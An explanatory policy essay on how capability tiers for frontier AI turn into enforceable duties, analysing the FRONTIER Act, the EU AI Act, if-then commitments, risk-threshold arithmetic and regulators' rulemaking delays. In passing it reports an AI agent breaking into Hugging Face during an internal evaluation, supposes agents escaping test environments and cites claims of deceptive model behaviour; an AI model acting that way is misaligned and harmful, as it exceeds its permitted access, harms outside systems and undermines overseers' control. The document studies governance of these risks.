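# Capability-tiered obligations for frontier AI and the delay between classifying a hazard and writing enforceable rules

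## What a capability tier is, and the steps from a hazard class to an enforceable rule

A capability tier is a class of AI models that share a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Tiers matter mostly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. The idea resembles a building code, which sets stricter requirements for a house near a fault line than for the same house elsewhere. A tier creates no enforceable duty until somebody writes down what the developer of such a model must do and gives a regulator or a court the power to enforce it. The delay is the time from when the law defines a class of hazard to when someone can enforce a duty attached to it.

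OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the grade above "High" in OpenAI's safety framework, the document in which a developer sets its own capability tiers and safeguards. A model earns the grade if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

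In response to the grade, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, tightened isolation and monitoring, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. But OpenAI had also written the definition, chosen the safeguards and assessed them, and no US federal law specified what a Critical model requires.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) found no federal regulation of frontier development but named three jurisdictions that do regulate it: the European Union, California and New York (whose law takes effect in January 2027). The EU's AI Act imposes cybersecurity and reporting requirements on models that pose a "systemic risk". The two state laws protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and transparency reports with risk assessments. As Sexton describes them, neither state law requires a specific safeguard once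 a model has Astra's capabilities.

### Hazard, risk, class, trigger and duty

Much of the vocabulary comes from disaster planning. A hazard, in UNDRR's *Definition* (UNDRR is the United Nations office for disaster risk), is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, or disrupt society or the environment. Risk also takes in who and what stands in the way. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* expresses it as the likelihood of loss over a given period, and PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives the usual formula:

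risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In Astra's case, the hazard is the ability to break into hardened systems. Exposure depends on how many people can use that ability and which systems they can reach, and vulnerability depends on how quickly the owners of those systems patch them. When OpenAI limited the advanced functions to a few testers, it reduced exposure but not the hazard.

A class is a group of models that the law treats alike because they present a similar hazard. A trigger is a fact that brings a duty into force, such as a test result, the amount of training compute (the number of operations used to train the model), or a company's revenue. The duty is what the developer must then do or refrain from doing. A self-executing duty binds as written in the statute, without any further rule. Other duties require a delegated rule, which a regulator writes under a power granted by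 the statute.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, mixes the two kinds. It would cover any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers that depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. None of these tiers is based on capability, but each large developer would have to publish a framework with thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage, through specified routes such as help with a weapon or escape from the developer's control.

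### Five triggers

| Trigger | Who measures it | When the answer arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The developer, an outside tester or a government institute | During or after training | OpenAI's Critical level |
| Training compute | The developer | Before training, from the plan for the run | 10^25 operations in the EU; 10^26 in California and New York |
| Company size | The company's accountants | At any time | FRONTIER Act: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
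| Use | Whoever can count users or dependent products | After release | The EU's 45 million monthly users for very large online platforms |
| Estimated risk | The developer or a specialist assessor | After testing, once the release plan is clear | Aviation limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour |

Measured capability is more closely tied to the hazard than any other trigger that can be tested today, but the results come late. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that abilities can appear unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base a pre-training duty on them. Tests also become outdated. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing, and OpenAI, worried about contamination (the answers may have been in the training data), built a replacement from 20 recent vulnerabilities and also brought in experts. Even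 a sound capability test doesn't measure how people will use the model after release, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. But compute is a distant proxy for the hazard. Schuett and colleagues note that it stands in for capability, which itself only stands in for risk. In November 2023, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) described three practical problems. Techniques that take little compute can change a model's behaviour a great deal after the main training run. Image models need far less compute than language models, so one number cannot suit both. And better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of compute. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, and Sexton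 cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the number above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in 2025 to 239 by 2030.

Adjusting the compute threshold helps only if the regulator can lower it as well as raise it. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous would not be covered until Congress amended the law. EU authorities, by contrast, can designate a model below 10^25 operations based on its capabilities.

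Company size is the easiest trigger to check and probably the least connected to the hazard. Stanford CRFM rejected it outright, because start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built the most influential models while many large firms built narrow ones. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by counting spending on AI, since a start-up with few staff can still have enormous computing bills. But it also requires revenue, so a laboratory that spent $1 billion on research and sold almost nothing would fall outside the "large" tier.

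Bommasani preferred a trigger based on use, arguing that demonstrated impact is the reason for scrutiny in the first place. He conceded that nobody had the means to track which products depend on which models, and that such a trigger comes too late to affect a model's original development. It can also miss models that are dangerous before release. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one of the OpenAI models involved had no outside users because it had not been released.

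Estimated risk would be the best trigger for obligations if anyone could calculate it for AI. Aviation regulators can calculate it for aircraft because they have failure records and know how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that AI lacks both the records and that understanding, and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. The Forum is an industry body and developers' frameworks already use capability thresholds, so that judgment partly describes existing practice, but its reasoning about the missing data seems right.

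In practice, legislators combine triggers, first using compute to decide who must run the tests and then using the test results to decide whether more duties follow. Somebody still has to specify what happens after a bad result, which is the hard part.

### From a hazard to a penalty

It takes seven steps to punish a developer for being careless with a dangerous capability. Someone identifies the hazard, the law defines a class, someone places a model in that class, someone writes the duty, the duty comes into force, someone checks compliance, and a regulator or court punishes a breach. Each step can add months or years of delay.

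Identification can be quick. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, more than two and a half years before it put a model at the Critical level. Identification is harder for outsiders. Stanford CRFM complained that most companies in 2023 did not publish their compute, their test results or the downstream use of their models, so governments could not tell which developers would fall in which tier.

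The legislature is responsible for defining the hazard class, and bills can stall. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

A definition written quickly can also fail to cover what it was meant to cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that earned at least $500 million in the prior year for an operator offering them to others. It would require reports only of incidents that occur outside structured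 testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that had earned nothing, so the bill might not have covered it.

Deciding whether a model belongs in the class takes a calculation if the trigger is compute, but an investigation if the trigger is capability. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a Critical classification, with its own staff and complete access to the model. An outside regulator would presumably need longer, and a developer whose launch depended on the answer might dispute it. Someone also has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

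The next step is writing the duty. The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules: minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, criteria for when a modification is big enough to matter, and licensing terms for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would check whether a framework is adequate. The bill also creates the post of the official responsible, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so finding someone to fill it would use up part of the 180 days. Regulators often miss deadlines like this, as happened with California's rule for an ember-resistant strip five feet wide around houses.

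A duty may take effect some time after it is written into law. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. If the rules came more than six months late, that duty would begin without any official minimum. The duty to retain a verification organization could not be met at all without licensing rules, because no organization could be licensed.

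To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to judge every element of the plan adequate. Nobody yet knows how many applicants could pass. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek civil penalties in court of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

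The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary determination and for 90 days on a full written finding. Defying such an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. The Secretary does not appear to have to wait for the 180-day rules before using this power. However, the power is for emergencies and would not establish what developers should do beforehand.

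### How regulators write duties in the US and the EU

American agencies normally make binding rules through notice and comment, the procedure in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register and invites public comments, often for 30 to 60 days. It must then consider the comments, answer the significant points and publish a final rule with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House reviews important rules before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. An agency may skip the comment stage for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly.

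Anyone whom the rule injures can then sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or failed to follow required procedures. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Agencies therefore spend much of their time before publication on the evidence and analysis they would need in court. A deadline of 180 days is short for this work, because a 60-day comment period alone takes a third of it.

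The EU's process is different because the AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its core duties apply without further legislation, and four other instruments adjust them or add detail.

- Delegated acts are binding measures by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, amends specified parts of the law, including the compute threshold. Parliament or the Council of member states can block one within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.
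- Guidelines give the Commission's reading of the law. They do not bind courts.
- Codes of practice are voluntary documents that developers, independent experts and others draft with the Commission's AI Office. A developer that follows an adequate code can use it to show compliance, and one that declines has to show compliance some other way.
- Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it enjoys a presumption that it meets the legal requirements which the standard covers.

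When an American statute leaves an agency to define a duty, developers have no obligation under it until the agency's final rule takes effect. In the EU, a duty can become binding on schedule while the code or standard that explains how to meet it is still in draft, so developers and regulators have to guess what will count as compliance.

### Principles and rules

Part of the delay depends on how much detail a duty needs. Schuett and colleagues contrast a high-level principle, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with a specific rule, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a prescribed protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would reduce the risk, but they take more work to enforce.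 Most duties fall between the two, and a single law can mix them. The FRONTIER Act would set a broad principle by having verification organizations assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a specific rule by giving them 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

For frontier AI, the same chapter recommends starting mostly with principles under close oversight, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who doubts these assumptions should want more rules sooner.

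A legislature can put a principle into force on the day a law takes effect, but some of the delay then shifts to enforcement. Until a regulator or court decides what "safe" requires of a particular model, a developer can argue that it has complied, and the first enforcement case may take up the time saved in writing the duty.

### Four views

People take four main positions on who should define the tiers and write the duties. Some want legislators to write each tier's duties into the statute in advance, so that they bind as soon as a model reaches that tier. Others want legislators to define the classes and leave the duties to a regulator, which can revise them as it learns. A third group would let developers set the tiers in their own frameworks and have licensed outsiders check whether those frameworks are adequate. Sceptics reject capability as a legal trigger, or would wait until the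 hazards are clearer.

They disagree about whether anyone can measure capability reliably enough to base a legal duty on the result, and whether a legislature can write duties that will still fit future models. They also disagree about how far to trust a regulator to meet its deadlines, and whether an evaluator hired by the developer will ever fail its client. Finally, they give different weight to the harm that may occur while waiting for a rule and the harm from adopting a bad rule early.

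## The case for writing each tier's duties into law in advance

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator 180 days to write its first rules. If an agency had started drafting on the day of the warning and met that deadline, its rules would have arrived five months after the release. Advocates of writing the duties into the statute in advance want to close that gap. If Congress had already specified what the developer of a Critical model must do, those duties would have bound OpenAI without further rulemaking on 1 September, the day it classified Astra.

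An agency that is short of staff, or whose leaders dislike the law, could still enforce it weakly. But the duty would still exist, and if the statute also let state attorneys general sue, they could enforce it without the agency. Capability tests are unreliable enough to give a developer grounds to dispute its result, but it could no longer argue that it had no obligation.

Duties may also be easier to pass before anyone has built a dangerous model, because no company knows whether it will be the first to face them. After a bad test result, one company has a finished product, investors waiting for it and a strong reason to lobby. Conditional duties may also be easier to agree on, as Holden Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Legislators who expect dangerous capabilities soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expect them never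 to arrive would give up little more than the cost of testing.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* also credits METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models), the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government.

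Karnofsky's worked example starts from a "tripwire", the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

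The idea spread quickly among developers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. These policies are voluntary, but Karnofsky presented them partly as prototypes for regulation, and their history gives some support to the case for a statute. In 2024, OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and the further development of any that still scored above "high". OpenAI published a second version in April 2025, and by the time Astra reached Critical, release depended on whether OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough. The old wording might not have stopped Astra either, since it relied on scores taken after safeguards. But OpenAI could change the wording on its own authority, which it could not do with a statute.

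The usual analogy is with biosafety levels, on which Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its policy. American laboratories sort work with microbes into four levels. At level 1, scientists handle organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, often on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits in an isolated part of the building. A scientist who plans to study a known virus can look up the level and the laboratory requirements before ordering a sample.

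The analogy with laboratories fails because a laboratory chooses its organism and then prepares the room, whereas an AI developer learns what its model can do during or after training, when it already holds the weights. A duty to guard the weights of a dangerous model would therefore start too late if it depended on the final test.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It recommends that developers put a model in a provisional tier before training, based on the planned compute, data and design, and then reclassify it at checkpoints during training, after training, and again after release if the threat changes. Developers would start protecting the model against theft once it had a provisional tier. According to the memo, forecasting a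 model's tier works less well for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for models that gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer.

### From a tolerated risk to a capability tier

A legislature that writes duties in advance also has to decide where each tier begins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a method that starts by setting a limit on tolerable risk, stated as the likelihood of a given amount of harm. The next step is to build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to that harm. The tier begins at the level of ability where, according to the risk model, the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

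Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose that groups attempt a certain kind of biological attack 20 times a year, and that society tolerates 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. The highest tolerable chance of success per attempt is then:

0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005

If the chance without AI is 0.0002, the tier begins at a model that multiplies that chance by 2.5. Testers might estimate the multiplier by giving one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then comparing how the two groups do on harmless tasks that resemble the real steps.

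The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to know well. The table shows how the answer changes if the true number is ten times lower or higher. The third column shows the results when total risk is limited to 0.01 successes a year, as in the example. The last column applies the same limit only to the risk that AI adds.

| Attempts a year | Expected successes a year without AI | Tier begins if the law limits total risk | Tier begins if the law limits added risk |
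|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 25 times the chance without AI | 26 times |
| 20 | 0.004 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 200 | 0.04 | No possible line: the risk is over the limit without AI | 1.25 times |

With 2 attempts a year, a model could make an attacker 20 times more likely to succeed and still fall below the tier. With 200 attempts, total risk exceeds the limit even without AI, so that limit can't be used to set the tier's threshold. Where the danger already exists without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk and to state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

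That raises the question of what to compare a new model with. If the baseline includes the models already on the market, each release may add another 0.01, so the total can keep rising. The number of attempts may also rise, because a model that made weapons easier to build would probably attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rose from 20 to 40, the line for total risk would fall from 2.5 to 1.25.

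The legal trigger should also allow for errors in testing. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. If a test might read a quarter too low, a model with a true multiplier of 2.5 could score about 1.9, so the legal trigger should be 1.9. A duty triggered by "cannot rule out" would provide a similar buffer. In Astra's case, it would have applied to OpenAI 25 days earlier than a duty triggered by a firm classification.

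Choosing the tolerated risk is a political decision, and other industries offer limited help. Many regulators use the same figure, one in a million a year, for an individual's acceptable risk of death. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Regulators also have to decide which hazards a limit covers. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A law with separate AI tiers for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise have to divide the total tolerated risk among them.

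Koessler and colleagues conclude that tolerated risk should inform the choice of capability tiers but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still poor. They still see value in setting the risk limit before estimating the risk, since a company that sees the estimate first has a strong incentive to choose a limit that makes it acceptable. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit.

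A legislature using this method would do well to state the tolerated risk and the assumed number of attempts next to the tier. If intelligence agencies later revised the assumed number from 20 to 60, anyone could work out how far the threshold should move. If the statute gave only the threshold, legislators would have to argue about the tolerated risk again.

### A bill with four levels of concern

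The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is probably the fullest attempt to turn this view into legislation. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published it as a model bill in April 2024. It would create a new federal agency and sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*.

| Level of concern | Which systems | Duties |
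|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium | At first, those trained with at least 10^24 operations that meet no higher definition | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and stop training and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment |
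| Extremely high | The agency would define them within 12 months | The agency would write deployment requirements within 30 months |

The medium level comes closest to what supporters of this view want. The statute lists the developer's duties, and a test score triggers the order to stop training without an agency decision. At the high level, the statute requires permits but leaves most of the criteria for granting them to the agency. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days. For a deployment permit, the panel would consider factors such as evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably does what its developers intend), plans to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could spread on its own. The panel could also weigh the applicant's reputation.

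Mowshowitz, who supports most of the bill's aims, disliked the scoring because a company might spend heavily on a system without knowing what would win approval, and because officials could favour applicants they liked. He wanted more of the criteria to be fixed requirements. He also complained that the bill postponed even a provisional definition of the top level. So the most complete bill of this kind is least specific about the most dangerous systems, and for those it relies on an agency to meet deadlines of one year and two and a half years.

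However, the permits could shift the burden of delay from the public to developers. A developer of a high-concern system would commit a crime by using or improving it without a permit. If that prohibition took effect before the agency had finished its criteria, a slow agency would hold up the developer instead of leaving the public without protection, much as a strict default rule would. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency well staffed, but also a reason to fight the bill. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, promptly called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint.

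The successor bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, works differently. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes it, the bill would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and require the rest to satisfy independent auditors before a federal office granted a deployment permit. This would leave more of the judgement about safeguards to auditors and officials.

An outright ban needs less detail than a permit because the duty is complete on the day the ban becomes law. In a proposal for the UK, the campaign group ControlAI lists capabilities that no system may have, including general intelligence beyond the human level, and would let a regulator enforce these prohibitions even against models below the proposal's other thresholds. But ControlAI would also ban any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument that the system is safe,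 and somebody would have to decide which arguments are robust.

### Which safeguards to fix, and who should fix them

Participants at the Oxford meeting supported deciding in advance which safeguards go with each tier, but did not settle who should choose them. Caputo and colleagues describe two approaches. In the first, the developer gets a risk budget, estimates the risk its system poses, chooses its own safeguards and shows that together they bring the risk within that budget. In the second, a regulator prescribes safeguards for each tier regardless of cost.

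The risk budget lets developers look for cheaper protection, but it works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk. The memo suggests that prescribed safeguards may be better while the science of measuring this is undeveloped, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against safety. It gives protection against the theft of weights as an example of a safeguard that might be worth requiring at any cost. This protection is a good candidate for a statute because stolen weights are dangerous whether the thief wants to make a virus or launch a cyberattack, and because a thief can retrain a model to remove its refusals.

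Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public, not companies, should decide how much risk society accepts. A coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals has since made a similar demand. In a letter of 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked US Senate leaders to let the government set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. The signatories, who include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than federal law.

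The letter is evidence of broad support among advocacy groups for binding federal standards. It includes no request for capability tiers or for Congress to write the standards itself, and a statute directing an agency to write them would meet the letter's central demand equally well.

### When the hazard turns out differently

A legislature that writes duties in advance has to guess what the danger will look like and may be wrong. The two duties in Karnofsky's example protect against a user who extracts dangerous advice and a thief who steals the weights. The Hugging Face breach involved neither, because the agent was running in OpenAI's own evaluation. Even if a statute had applied the same two duties to cyber capabilities, the breach could have happened while OpenAI was in full compliance.

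Defenders can answer that people who wait to see the hazard tend to redefine it when it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. The post argues that models have now done this or come close, and that companies should act as if they had made the commitment. A sceptic could reply that the trigger was too vague for the commitment to be worth keeping. Both could be right, which is a reason to write triggers precisely and set a procedure for changing them.

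Scheduled reviews are one way to correct thresholds written into law in advance. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have the agency review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. As Mowshowitz points out, the agency should also have to ask whether each threshold is still necessary. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite bias, because its compute threshold could only rise. A review must be able to move a threshold in either direction to correct both those set too low and those set too high.

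Expiry dates put more pressure on the legislature to review a duty, because the duty lapses if it doesn't act. But if Congress deadlocked, the duty would disappear while the hazard remained, which is the kind of stalling that writing duties in advance is meant to prevent. It would be safer to let only the detailed safeguards expire and keep the general duty permanent. If a required method of filtering users' requests lapsed, the developer would still have to stop determined users from getting help with a weapon.

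The most useful addition is probably a power for the regulator to amend the safeguards. Amendments would need the same notice, comment and court review as any other rule, so they could take just as long, but developers would meanwhile be bound by the old duty instead of none. That helps if the old duty still does some good, as protecting the model weights would. It helps much less if the duty is a list of tests that new models pass without becoming any safer, because the developer can then truthfully claim to have obeyed the law.

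## The case for a regulator that writes the duties after the law is passed

If a regulator will have to amend the safeguards anyway, Congress could also let it write the first version. Congress would decide which developers the law covers and what the rules must achieve, and the regulator would write the details. Supporters accept the initial delay because they expect the regulator to write duties that fit the models available at the time, and because it could revise those duties without another Act of Congress.

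Supporters mainly argue that legislators cannot foresee the technical content of the duties. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that criteria written for today's models will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". He adds that the model may not remain the right thing to regulate, because controls on a model can miss what customers do when they adapt it or build it into a product.

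An agency also receives information that legislators don't. The FRONTIER Act, the main American bill of this kind, would have developers report safety incidents confidentially. Large developers would also summarise, usually every three months, the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The regulator would have to review its rules for safety frameworks at least once a year. If several developers reported in one quarter that AI agents had escaped from test environments, the regulator could propose stricter isolation at once, even if none of the cases were public.

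This works only if the reports are honest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill does open a confidential channel to the public, which employees could presumably use, but that channel is for safety incidents, and the bill does not bar employers from firing people who use it.

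Congress also legislates slowly, which is a problem for any plan that relies on it to update safeguards every year. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They split it up, and by mid-September none of the parts had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

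Delegation does expose the duties to the court challenges that agency rules face. Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly giving the agency discretion, because judges still respect discretion that a statute clearly grants. The FRONTIER Act does this in places, for example by directing the regulator to update its framework rules as it finds "necessary or appropriate".

### Who falls into each tier of the FRONTIER Act

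The bill introduced in the US House of Representatives counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. It is unclear under the bill whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

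For the two higher tiers, a developer adds up its own and its affiliates' revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. Each tier's duties add to those of the tiers below it, so a very large developer must meet every duty in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
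| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

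Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) correctly reports that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. Saxena was wrong to write that the bill would set obligations "according to what a system can do". A start-up with $40 million of revenue and a model as capable as Astra would have only the duties in the first row, while a very large company would have all the duties even if its frontier models were harmless. Capability matters only in the developer's own framework and in the emergency powers.

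King wants Congress to pass the bill, but he would amend it so that either revenue or spending alone is enough for the top tier and the regulator can lower the compute threshold. He would also prefer to add a second way for a model to count as a frontier model, by scoring high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the Department of Commerce chooses and updates. That addition would bring the bill much closer to the capability-based law that Saxena described. It would also require the department to replace each benchmark as models became too capable for it.

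### An office created in one line

Nearly all of this work would fall to the new Under Secretary. The bill creates the post in its definitions and specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder. No section sets up an office, authorises money for it or gives it special powers to hire technical staff. Fees from large developers may cover only the cost of registration.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have given oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works with leading developers, and funded it with $300 million over three years. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

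The Under Secretary would also have to open channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks within the 180 days allowed for the three sets of rules. After that, the office would license verification organizations, read every developer's incident reports, settle disputes over redactions within 30 days, and review the coverage thresholds every two years. The post would not require Senate confirmation, so the Secretary could save some time by filling it on the first day. But an Under Secretary with no budget would have to borrow staff from elsewhere in the department.

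King defends the design by arguing that the government would not need to do most of the technical work. Outside specialists would judge developers' safeguards, while the department would set licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. He also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply evaluation methods without becoming a regulator.

This answer is reasonable for the later years, when licensed organizations would be doing the assessments, but weaker for the first 180 days. To write the licensing rules and judge applicants' plans, the office would need people who could tell a good evaluation method from a bad one, and developers and would-be verification organizations are trying to hire the same people.

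### What happens if a 180-day deadline passes

The bill does not penalize the department for missing the deadline to write the rules. It also contains no default rule, meaning a strict requirement that takes effect if the department is late. Under general administrative law, someone with standing could ask a court to order the department to act, but lawsuits take time and courts usually respond by setting a timetable. The effect of a delay therefore depends on what must happen before each duty takes effect.

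| Duty or power | What it waits for | If the Under Secretary is late |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or modified model | Nothing | It binds, but developers judge for themselves which modifications are substantial |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | A fixed date, one year after enactment for existing large developers | They start anyway, with no official minimum for the framework |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | A reporting channel, due in 180 days | Developers have no official channel to report through |
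| Lawsuits by state attorneys general | Their opting in, under rules that the Under Secretary may write but need not | States may have no way to opt in, which leaves enforcement to the US Attorney General |
| Assessment by a verification organization | The first licence | The duty does not start |
| Emergency orders | Nothing | The Secretary can still issue them |

The wait is longest for the assessment, because the bill sets no date for granting the first licence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. If the first organization then took six months to get its licence, existing very large developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to retain a licensed organization. The first report could then arrive as late as August 2029, two and a half years after enactment, even if every deadline were met. If the licensing rules came a year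 late, the first report could slip to August 2030.

Registration is the one duty where delay by the office might hurt developers. From one year after enactment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, filed in a form that the Under Secretary prescribes. Read literally, this provision would require every large developer to stop work if nobody prescribed a form. A court would probably refuse to enforce that reading, and the penalty of $10,000 a day is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion. But Congress could write an effective default rule along the same lines, by barring new releases until the framework rules were issued and setting a penalty large enough to matter to developers. Developers would then press for the rules to be issued on time.

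Delay in writing the federal duties would do more harm because the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This ban has no start date of its own, so it would apply on enactment, a year before large developers owed a framework. It is aimed at existing laws too, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier-safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets.

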